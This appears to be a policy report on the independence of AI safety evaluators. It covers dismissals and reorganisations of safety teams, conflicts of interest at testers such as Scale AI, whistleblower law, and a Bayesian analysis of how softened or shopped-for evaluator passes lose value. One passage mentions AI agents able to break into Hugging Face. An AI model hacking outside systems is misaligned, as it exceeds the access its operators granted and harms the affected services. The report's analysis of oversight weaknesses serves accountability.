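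Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant research and had gone to internal reviewers only a day before its deadline, when they needed two weeks. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter calling the episode research censorship. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts it had raised among staff, but Google did not reverse the decision. In February 2021 the company fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

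The paper still came out that March and became widely cited. Google could not suppress its argument because the evidence was mostly public. A company could suppress a test of an unreleased model much more easily, since a dismissed employee loses access to the model and can't repeat the test.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Tech Brew relays a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The team was therefore short of resources well before OpenAI closed it in May 2024.

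Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and complained that safety had lost out to new products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. This can be sensible, because people who build models may listen more readily to a colleague than to a separate department. But a separate team has its own leader and budget, and outsiders can notice when it loses them.

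Superalignment did long-term research, while OpenAI's preparedness team was responsible for testing whether new models could cause a catastrophe. In July 2024 OpenAI moved that team's head, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning, and said he would still work on safety. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the next version of its safety framework, and that a committee called the Safety Advisory Group now handled all safety governance. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness.

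The work of judging catastrophic risk had changed hands twice in less than a year, though neither move looks like a punishment. Candela wrote enthusiastically about returning to hands-on work, and a good researcher may be more useful to a company on a new project.

OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving the company (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave. He later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so his departure may have done more for outside evaluation than staying would have.

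Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". The figure is one critic's estimate, but a loss near that size would have disrupted the work even if OpenAI had replaced everyone quickly.

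### David Robinson and three dismissals

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He wrote that trial and error had worked well for OpenAI but was no longer safe now that its agents could do things like break into Hugging Face. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

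Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He did not think new laws would be enough. He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for this, as OpenAI had that same week cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests.

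According to these outlets, Robinson complained about haste, not about false statements in the 12 reports, so the reports may accurately describe tests that were too hurried. He also knew what each report had left out and why. Now that he has left, his successor will have to learn this from whatever notes and colleagues remain.

Two days before Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had parted with three other researchers. The company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that all three worked on safety and had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

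If the material described, say, an unpatched weakness, almost any employer would have acted. If it was evidence that OpenAI had understated a danger, the public had an interest in someone outside the company knowing about it. The public accounts don't make clear which is closer to the truth. Either way, safety staff at OpenAI now have reason to be careful about talking to the outside groups that evaluate its models.

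### Whether safety staff should leave

In an essay for Transformer on 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier AI companies. He argued that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a safety team can increase the danger by making a reckless launch look responsible.

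Bengio has an interest in whether employees stay or resign. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and wants them to join efforts like it. He also concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason to stay. Someone has to run the tests that stop a bad launch, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have reached customers if everyone able to test it properly had already resigned.

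Another argument for staying is that less careful people would fill the empty jobs. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, describes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) how former colleagues feel trapped by this reasoning, because others will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The argument is strongest for an evaluator who can delay a launch and much weaker for one whose reports nobody acts on, since replacing that evaluator would change little.

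Employees who stay at a company can still speak out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned of catastrophe, key staff who remained publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them was Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. A company that tolerates such statements gives outsiders some reason to believe its evaluators can report bad news internally, although a general warning about AI is safer to make than a specific one about a product due out next month.

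Benton chose to join METR because, in Benton's view, people outside the companies can't see what is happening at the frontier. Such a move used to mean giving up most of one's access. It means losing less now that some METR staff work inside Anthropic, although those staff still need the company's permission to be there.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons, including AI-enabled ones, work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. It reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so it does not answer to the military services that want the weapons.

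In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In a memo quoted by Military Times (2025), he cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. In *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cut might get weapons to troops faster but risked removing independent oversight.

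| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, civilian and military | 94 | 46 |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per authorised civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The first row, from Military Times, shows the size Hegseth ordered. The next two rows come from an August 2026 letter by members of Congress's armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Programmes per post almost tripled, even though the office had dropped about a third of its programmes.

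According to Senator Warren's office (2025), the Pentagon sent the senator a "current" list of 251 programmes in August 2025. Two days later, DOT&E removed 94 of them, together worth at least $74.5 billion, from its website and backdated the new list to late July.

The best evidence on what happened to the testing is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had to take on more programmes, or programmes they lacked the expertise to judge. The Pentagon also stopped work on a support contract, which disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The order abolished the posts of the senior deputies who had kept the office running steadily from one administration to the next.

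Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. These staff have an interest in getting their colleagues back, and GAO did not count such faults. Counting them would be very hard, because a fault that nobody tests for leaves no record until something goes wrong. In June 2026 the office was still short of people and was analysing its workload at Congress's request.

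DOT&E had a founding statute and a legal duty to report, two protections that the American and British AI institutes lack. The statute kept the office in existence but did not set its size. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and lawmakers say the Pentagon is not complying. The office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by the end of July 2026. A law to protect an AI testing centre would therefore need to set a minimum budget and specify where, and for how long, its reports must stay public.

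### Reviewers of self-driving cars and medical devices

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates crashes involving self-driving cars. In February 2025 it dismissed about 4% of its staff, roughly 30 people, in cuts driven by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Many of them worked in a small office for automation safety that the agency had set up in 2023. NHTSA called the cuts modest and said it had grown by 30% under President Biden and had kept the posts critical to its mission. Critics pointed out that the agency was investigating Tesla, Musk's company. Further departures, mostly voluntary, were due to reduce NHTSA's staff from 772 to 555.

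The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dismissed recently hired medical-device staff that month, including specialists who reviewed devices that use AI. Within about two weeks it was asking many of them back. The device makers' trade association had objected to the dismissals.

Medical device companies have a reason to defend the FDA's reviewers, because they can't sell many kinds of device until the FDA has reviewed them, and they pay fees towards the cost. Fewer reviewers would mean longer waits. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so a weaker NHTSA wouldn't necessarily delay a launch. American AI developers are mostly in the same position as carmakers. If the law required an evaluator's approval before each release, developers would have a reason to want evaluators well staffed, but also more reason to want them lenient.

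These staff numbers don't measure how much worse the reviews became. An agency can finish as many reviews as before by checking each case less thoroughly, and an outsider who counts only finished reviews would see no change.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI sold training data to most of the leading developers and also ran a laboratory that evaluated their models. In early 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests together. Scale AI said it would run the tests on developers' models, and the developers could share the results with government institutes around the world. It also said the government would help create the benchmarks while "independent entities" did the technical testing, so the government would not have to build an expensive testing system of its own.

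In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The shares carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Summer Yue, the research director quoted in Scale's announcement of the government agreement, later also joined Meta.

Scale said that it remained independent and would not give Meta its other customers' confidential information. But Google, one of its largest customers, reportedly planned to cut ties, and OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale, which it had begun to do before the deal.

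The rivals were mainly withdrawing from data contracts rather than evaluations, but they feared that Meta would learn what they were building, and an evaluator with access to unreleased models could reveal even more. The purchase could therefore weaken Scale's evaluations even if its staff remained fair, because rivals might no longer give them enough access. Anyone using Scale's tests to compare Meta's models with others would also have to trust a company almost half owned by Meta.

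A government that relies on a private tester can't normally stop a developer from buying a stake in that tester. The government could write a contract that ends automatically if a developer does so, but it would then need another tester ready to take over. The FRONTIER Act would go further by banning financial ties between developers and evaluators, but only for licensed evaluators.

### OpenAI and Promptfoo

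OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software that finds security and safety faults in AI applications. The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions. In June OpenAI began winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. This suggests the purchase was proceeding as planned, but doesn't confirm that it closed.

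Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. They promised that it would stay open source and keep serving its customers. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is less worrying than Meta's stake in Scale because Promptfoo supplies a testing tool and does not evaluate models itself. Customers choose their own tests, can run them on their own computers and can read the code. If OpenAI changed the software to favor its models, someone could notice, and others could continue development from an earlier version.

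OpenAI could influence results more subtly by deciding what to improve first. Suppose it made weekly updates to the attacks that work best on rivals' models, but updated those that work best on its own models only every three months. Each test would be sound, but a customer who used the standard settings would find more faults in the rivals' models. A company choosing between OpenAI and a competitor should therefore add some attacks from another source.

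Developers can also acquire expertise by hiring people. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's AI law, lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic and one adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but they leave fewer people who can check these companies from outside.

### Whistleblower protection

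California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to disclose evidence about their own risk management, so insiders must be able to speak up when the disclosures are wrong. The law protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes most in-house evaluators.

A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

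If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or transfer, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This burden matters because companies nearly always have another explanation.

SB 53's protection has large gaps. It would probably not protect someone who did what OpenAI's three researchers allegedly did, whatever the information showed, because a private safety organisation is not on the list of recipients. Nor would it probably protect someone who disclosed the information in a magazine essay. SB 53 sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act and counts only harm from a single incident, so an evaluator who found that a model gave dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time might not be protected. The law covers employees, so outside evaluators working under contract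 are in a weaker position.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would be broader than California's SB 53. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and reports to members of Congress as well as to regulators. It would protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger fell short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophe. Employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not make them give up these rights by contract. Like SB 53, the bill would not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients of reports.

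Both measures protect a person who has reported something. A company can withhold computing power from a team or break it up without retaliating against anyone for a report, so the measures would do little for a team like Superalignment, which did not get the computing power it was promised and then ceased to be a separate team.

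## How much a passing result is worth after evaluators change

When a company replaces the people who test its AI, outsiders rarely learn why, but they still have to decide how far to trust the next passing result. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, offers a way to put numbers on this. A result is evidence that a system is sound only if sound systems produce it more often than unsound ones do, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. As a formula:

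odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the result from a sound system divided by the chance of getting it from an unsound one. Odds are another way of writing a probability, so an 80% chance is the same as odds of 4 to 1.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being sound before anyone tests it, and an honest test passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones. Of 1,000 such systems, 760 of the 800 sound ones pass, as do 40 of the 200 unsound ones, so a system that passes has a 95% chance of being sound. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, and raises the odds that the system is sound from 4:1 to 19:1.

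### Softened and avoided failures

An evaluator may soften a failing result until it reads as a pass, or the company may replace the evaluator with one who passes the system. If *s* is the share of failing results that become passes in either way, a sound system passes with probability 0.95 + 0.05*s* and an unsound one with probability 0.20 + 0.80*s*. The table shows the effect on the 1,000 systems.

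| *s* | Sound systems that pass | Unsound systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 770 | 80 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 780 | 120 | 87% |
| 0.75 | 790 | 160 | 83% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 80% |

At *s* = 1 every system passes, so a pass provides no evidence and the chance stays at 80%. In *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper on how people interpret information, Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal neutral because it is equally likely whatever the truth is.

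A failing report, however, is as informative as one from an honest test at any value of *s* below 1. With an honest test, 40 sound systems and 160 unsound ones fail, so a failing system has a 20% chance of being sound. At *s* = 0.5, only 20 sound systems and 80 unsound ones fail, so the chance is still 20%. After a suspicious removal, people should therefore discount the new team's passing results but take its failing results as seriously as before.

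This assumes that the same share of failing results disappears for sound systems as for unsound ones. If a company hid half of its real failures but reported every false alarm, a system that failed would have a 33% chance of being sound. If it got evaluators to withdraw only false alarms, a system that passed would still have a 95% chance of being sound.

The damage depends on the starting figures, which are only illustrative. If a system has a 50% chance of being sound before testing, an honest pass raises that chance to 83%, but a pass at *s* = 0.5 raises it only to 62%. A change of evaluators therefore matters most for new kinds of system, because people know little about them apart from the test result. It also hurts developers whose systems are sound, because buyers can't tell an honest pass from a softened one and will trust both less.

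### Trying several evaluators

A developer can get much the same benefit without anyone softening a result. Suppose it hires three evaluators who are each as accurate as the honest test and whose mistakes are unrelated, then publishes only one pass. An unsound system has a 49% chance of passing at least one of the three tests, compared with 20% for a single test. The published pass is therefore worth 89%, and it would be worth 82% if the developer tried ten evaluators.

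Readers who knew all the results would reach very different conclusions.

| What readers know | Chance that the system is sound |
|---|---|
| One evaluator tested it and passed it | 95% |
| Three tested it and all passed it | 99.8% |
| Three tested it and two passed it | 85% |
| Three tested it and only one passed it | 7% |
| Three tested it and at least one passed it | 89% |

The developer could publish the same report in all five cases. The number of evaluators it hired can matter as much as the report's contents.

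A developer gains less by shopping for a favorable evaluator when evaluators make the same mistakes. If they would all miss the same flaws, later opinions would match the first. Correlated errors make a panel of AI judges weaker than it looks, but they would also limit this abuse. Evaluators with different methods are more informative, but only if readers see all their results.

A developer can also have fair reasons to seek a second opinion. Of the 40 sound systems that fail an honest test, 38 would pass a second one. But so would 32 of the 160 unsound systems that fail. A system that has failed once and then passed once therefore has a 54% chance of being sound. A developer that thinks its first evaluator made a mistake should be free to hire another, as long as it publishes both reports.

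### Whether switching auditors buys better opinions

There are good statistics on companies switching financial auditors, because listed companies in the United States must report every change of auditor. An auditor can give a company's accounts a clean opinion or an unfavourable one, which most often warns that the company may not survive. Changing auditors to avoid an unfavourable opinion is called opinion shopping.

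Older research suggested that companies did not get better opinions by changing auditors. Chow, for example, found that American companies changed auditors more often after an unfavourable opinion but did not tend to get cleaner ones afterwards. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, objected to comparing opinions before and after a switch. He argued that the new auditor's opinion should be compared with the one the old auditor would have given if it had stayed.

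Comparing a company's audit opinions before and after it changes auditors can hide the benefit of the change. If a company's finances get worse, its risk of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor might rise from 20% to 40%. If it then switches to an auditor with whom the risk is 20%, the comparison shows no improvement, although the switch has halved the risk. Lennox also took into account British companies that kept their auditors, and found that companies were successfully shopping for favourable opinions.

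*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998, using data on 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. Lennox used each company's finances and previous audit opinion to predict how likely it was to get an unfavourable opinion from its existing auditor and from a new one. Companies dismissed their auditors more often when a new one would probably be more favourable.

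Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%) to opinion shopping. In these cases the old auditor was on average 18 percentage points more likely than the new one to give an unfavourable opinion. In the other 686, the new auditor was 1.7 points more likely to give one. Across all the dismissals, changing auditors lowered the chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of less than 2 points, which explains why earlier American studies had missed the opinion shopping.

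The 17% covers companies that stood to gain from switching auditors, but it doesn't show what their managers intended. Some would have switched anyway, perhaps to pay less, which was the most common reason among the companies that gave one. But the model also could not detect cases where a manager had learned privately that the auditor was about to object.

Later research mostly agrees that opinion shopping can work, but disagrees about when. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm. They contrast this with an earlier study that found successful shopping between partners in China. According to Compliance Week, a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, after the post-Enron reforms, linked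 opinion shopping to lower audit quality and more failures in audit reports.

A company can shop for a favorable opinion by keeping an auditor it can influence as well as by switching auditors, according to *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), an American Accounting Association press release about new research. An AI developer that stays with a friendly evaluator for years could have a higher *s* than one that changes evaluators often, and it would attract less suspicion.

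The best evidence for innocent switching comes from *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017), which found that American companies avoided warnings about their survival by moving between offices of the same audit firm. But the companies that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and had higher-quality accounts afterwards. They seem to have been escaping mistaken warnings, so a clean opinion would be worth as much as before.

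### When the reason for a removal is unknown

Outsiders who don't know why an evaluator left can treat *s* as an estimate. They might borrow Lennox's figure to put the chance that the company was avoiding bad findings at 17%, and assume that in that case half of later failures would become passes. The average value of *s* is then 0.085, and a pass is worth 93%. One unexplained departure is therefore a poor reason to ignore everything a company publishes afterwards, although the share of passing systems that are unsound rises by about a third, from 5% to 6.6%.

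The 17% comes from listed companies. All of them had to disclose the change of auditor, and many had a board committee overseeing the auditor. An AI developer can remove an evaluator without disclosure or board oversight, so a sceptic might prefer 60%, which would make a pass worth 90%. Either figure would have been defensible after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

The company's later results should change the estimate. With an honest test, a fifth of the systems in the example fail, so ten unrelated systems would all pass only 11% of the time. If a softened test turned half of those failures into passes, the chance would be 35%. Someone who began with a 30% suspicion that the test had softened this much should raise it to 58% after seeing ten passes and no failures. A published failure should lower the suspicion, because failures are more likely with an honest test. OpenAI's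 cancellation of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests was some evidence that its remaining testers could still report bad results.

Removing an evaluator affects old and new results differently. Reports the evaluator finished before anyone threatened their job keep their value, and if the company removed the evaluator for being too strict, the passes they gave deserve more trust than average. But the removal may also reveal that managers had been pressuring the whole team for some time, which would be a reason to discount earlier passes by its other members.

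Passing results can become less reliable even if the evaluator was changed for innocent reasons. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that switching made British audit reports less accurate because new auditors knew less about the company. Suppose an honest new evaluator of AI systems passes 35% of unsound ones because they don't yet know where to look, while their predecessor passed 20%. A pass then means a 92% chance that the system is sound, about the same as if the old evaluator had changed a fifth of all failures to passes. This loss of accuracy should shrink as the new evaluator learns. Lennox warned that a European proposal to make companies change auditors at fixed intervals could also reduce accuracy.

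The effect on colleagues who stay may be the largest. Suppose ten evaluators each find 20 failures a year. The company replaces one with someone who softens half of the failures they find, and the other nine, worried about their jobs, each soften one in ten. The replacement softens 10 failures, and the other nine soften 18 in total. Outsiders would probably look hardest at the replacement's reports, although most of the softened results would come from the evaluators who stayed. Those nine might also soften results after a legitimate dismissal if they didn't believe the company's explanation.

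### What silence means

A company that gets a bad result can also publish nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that rational buyers would then assume the worst. For example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples, knows how many are inside, and can stay silent but can't lie. A seller with three apples could get a better price by promising at least three, so buyers conclude from silence that the box is empty. They also take a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven, and sellers who understand this disclose everything.

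Applied to AI, the argument implies that developers would publish good results, so an unpublished result must be bad. If evaluators tested all 1,000 systems in the example and developers published every pass and no failure, a system with no published result would have a 20% chance of being sound, the same as a system known to have failed.

Inferring a bad result from a developer's silence is justified only under certain conditions. In Grossman's model, disclosure costs nothing, claims can be verified, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom also assumes that communication is free and that the audience can tell when information is being withheld. In AI, outsiders often don't know that a test took place, as would be the case for any company that withdrew from METR's pilot. Developers may also keep a good result private because the details would help attackers or competitors.

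These other reasons for secrecy quickly weaken silence as evidence against a developer. Suppose 30% of developers in the example never publish, whatever the result. The silent group then consists of 300 systems with a typical mix of quality and 140 failed systems from the other developers, and a system in it has a 61% chance of being sound. If 70% never publish, the figure is 75%, barely below the starting point of 80%, so a developer hiding a failure attracts little suspicion.

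Officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. Because the pause applied to all models, it gave no reason to think worse of any one of them.

Hiding failures doesn't by itself reduce the value of published passes. If each system is tested once and developers publish only the passes, 95% of those passes are still correct. Hiding a failure does harm when the developer then publishes a pass from another evaluator, or when people treat untested systems and failed ones alike.

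Silence about an evaluation would be more informative if developers announced each evaluation before it started, so that everyone would notice a missing report. It would also help if they published the conclusion even when they had to keep the methods secret.

### Telling a harmless change from a harmful one

American securities rules give investors some of the facts they need to judge a change of auditor. Under SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, guidance from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a listed company must report the change within four business days. The company has to disclose:

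- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed
- whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision
- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports was unfavourable
- any disagreement over those two years or since that could have affected the auditor's report, even if they later resolved it.

The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this account. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley, says the company must disclose it if the auditor refuses. It also warns companies against vague phrases such as "parted ways", which a headline used to describe OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers. The regulation, as reproduced on the legal website Chan Robles, defines a disagreement broadly. A difference of opinion counts even without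 an argument, but early differences that more facts cleared up don't.

The SEC's list does not include the reason for the change, and only a fifth of the companies in Lennox's American data volunteered one. Opinion shopping continued despite the rules. But disclosure can make it more expensive. Research that Lennox cites found that share prices fell when companies reported a change of auditor along with a disagreement.

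The timing of a dismissal can also help outsiders guess the motive. The dismissals that Lennox attributed to opinion shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. A company may wait to dismiss its auditor until it is fairly sure of a bad opinion, or may want to leave the new auditor little time to find problems. For the same reasons, an AI developer that replaces its evaluators just before a launch deserves more suspicion than one that does so just after.

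Auditor dismissals were less likely to look like shopping when the board's audit committee, which is supposed to protect the integrity of the audit, had approved them. Among companies with such a committee, 9% of approved dismissals looked like shopping, compared with 23% of those without recorded approval. Independent committee members were also more likely to leave when the committee disapproved of a dismissal. They may have resigned in protest or lost their seats for objecting, and either would be a warning sign.

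A similar notice for AI evaluators could cover in-house teams as well as outside firms, and transfers as well as dismissals. A letter from the departing evaluator would probably be the most useful part. Suppose evaluators confirm that there was no disagreement after 90% of harmless removals but only 30% of harmful ones. If a reader initially put the chance that a removal was harmful at 17%, a confirmation would lower it to 6%, and a refusal or a reported disagreement would raise it to 59%. Under the earlier assumption about softening, the next pass would be worth 94% after a confirmation and 90% otherwise. The letter would mean little, however, if a confidentiality agreement stopped the evaluator from writing freely.

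A period of overlap can show whether the new evaluators are as good as the old ones, which a notice can't. In the earlier example of a reassigned team, the old evaluators got dangerous help from the old model on 40 of 200 requests, and the new evaluators got it from the next model on 20. If the new team also tested the old model, a score near 40 would suggest that the new model is safer, and a score near 20 would suggest that the new team is less skilled. Ideally the old team would test the new model too, but a company is unlikely to bring back evaluators it has just dismissed.

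Keeping the evaluation methods unchanged helps when the old team has gone. Before anyone leaves, the company could store the test questions, scoring guide, software and time limits, preferably with an outsider, and require the new team to run the same test on the next model. The old test goes out of date as people find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, and developers can train on questions they have seen, so new evaluators should run it alongside their own tests.

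The most direct check is for a third body to repeat some of the tests, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. For example, if outsiders think half of failures become passes, they might put the chance that a passing system is sound at only 87%. If an honest re-tester also passes the system, that chance rises to 97% if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, or 95% if the re-tester has the same blind spots as the original test. If the re-tester fails the system and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance falls to 29%. The re-tester doesn't need to know why the company replaced its evaluators, but the company must not be able to choose the re-tester or stop it from publishing.

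## Who checks the evaluators

Anyone who re-checks an evaluator's work is also an evaluator, and may be careless or have interests of their own. There are four main ways to hold evaluators to account. Evaluators can follow a voluntary standard. A government can require them to have a licence, or a private body can accredit them, which means vouching for their competence. Someone else can re-check their work. People harmed by a bad evaluation can sue.

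| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Obvious conflicts of interest, if the evaluator wants to comply | Evaluators who ignore the standard |
| Licence or accreditation | Unqualified applicants and declared conflicts | Poor work done later, unless somebody inspects it |
| Re-checking | Wrong results and unsupported conclusions | Dangers that neither evaluator looked for |
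| Liability | Carelessness that leads to provable harm | Mistakes that have caused no harm yet, and harm too large for the evaluator to pay for |

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. No law requires evaluators to follow AEF-1.

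AEF-1's firmest rule on independence, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, bars people from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own equity in the company. The standard also calls for checks on evaluators' employment ties and for "sufficient" technical access, and it requires evaluators to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the AEF-1 rules. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules do not expressly forbid a competitor that discloses its stake from controlling the evaluator. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators may still go easy on a developer because they want to be invited back.

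Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. AEF-1's rule on shares might still disqualify him, depending on whether "immediate family" includes siblings. The job offer is harder to excuse, but the standard could easily deal with it by requiring evaluators to disclose any offer and barring them from joining the company for a year.

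No conflict-of-interest policy can remove the fear of losing access, though a contract or a law that guaranteed future access could.

The Forum's members also have ties to one another and to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the head of another group, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These past roles do not show that anyone has slanted a finding. But people who write rules for their own profession are unlikely to disqualify many of their colleagues, which may help explain why AEF-1 is lenient about past employment.

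The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), covers evaluators who work inside AI companies and is stricter in places. Under its conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings, and the evaluators should keep full editorial control. More than 200 people have signed the letter.

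The Forum can object to deals that seem to conflict with its letter, but it can't stop them, as two arrangements show. On 18 September, the day the Forum published the letter, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, which looks like other significant business with Anthropic. In October, METR accepted terms that let Anthropic require redactions, which arguably left METR without full editorial control.

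### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put legal requirements on evaluators, but its rules for the annual compliance auditor are much looser than those for the licensed IVO.

A large developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would need proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. It would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, though the developer could require it to read the records on site and could restrict note-taking.

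The lead auditor would have to sign the report, which would name everyone involved and describe their conflicts of interest, their methods, and the information they reviewed. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The bill bans financial interests without defining the term, so it is unclear whether free computing credits or the hope of a future contract would count. The ban applies to the audit firm, so an individual auditor who owned shares in the developer would apparently only have to disclose them. The auditor also needs no licence that could be revoked after bad work.

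### Licences for IVOs

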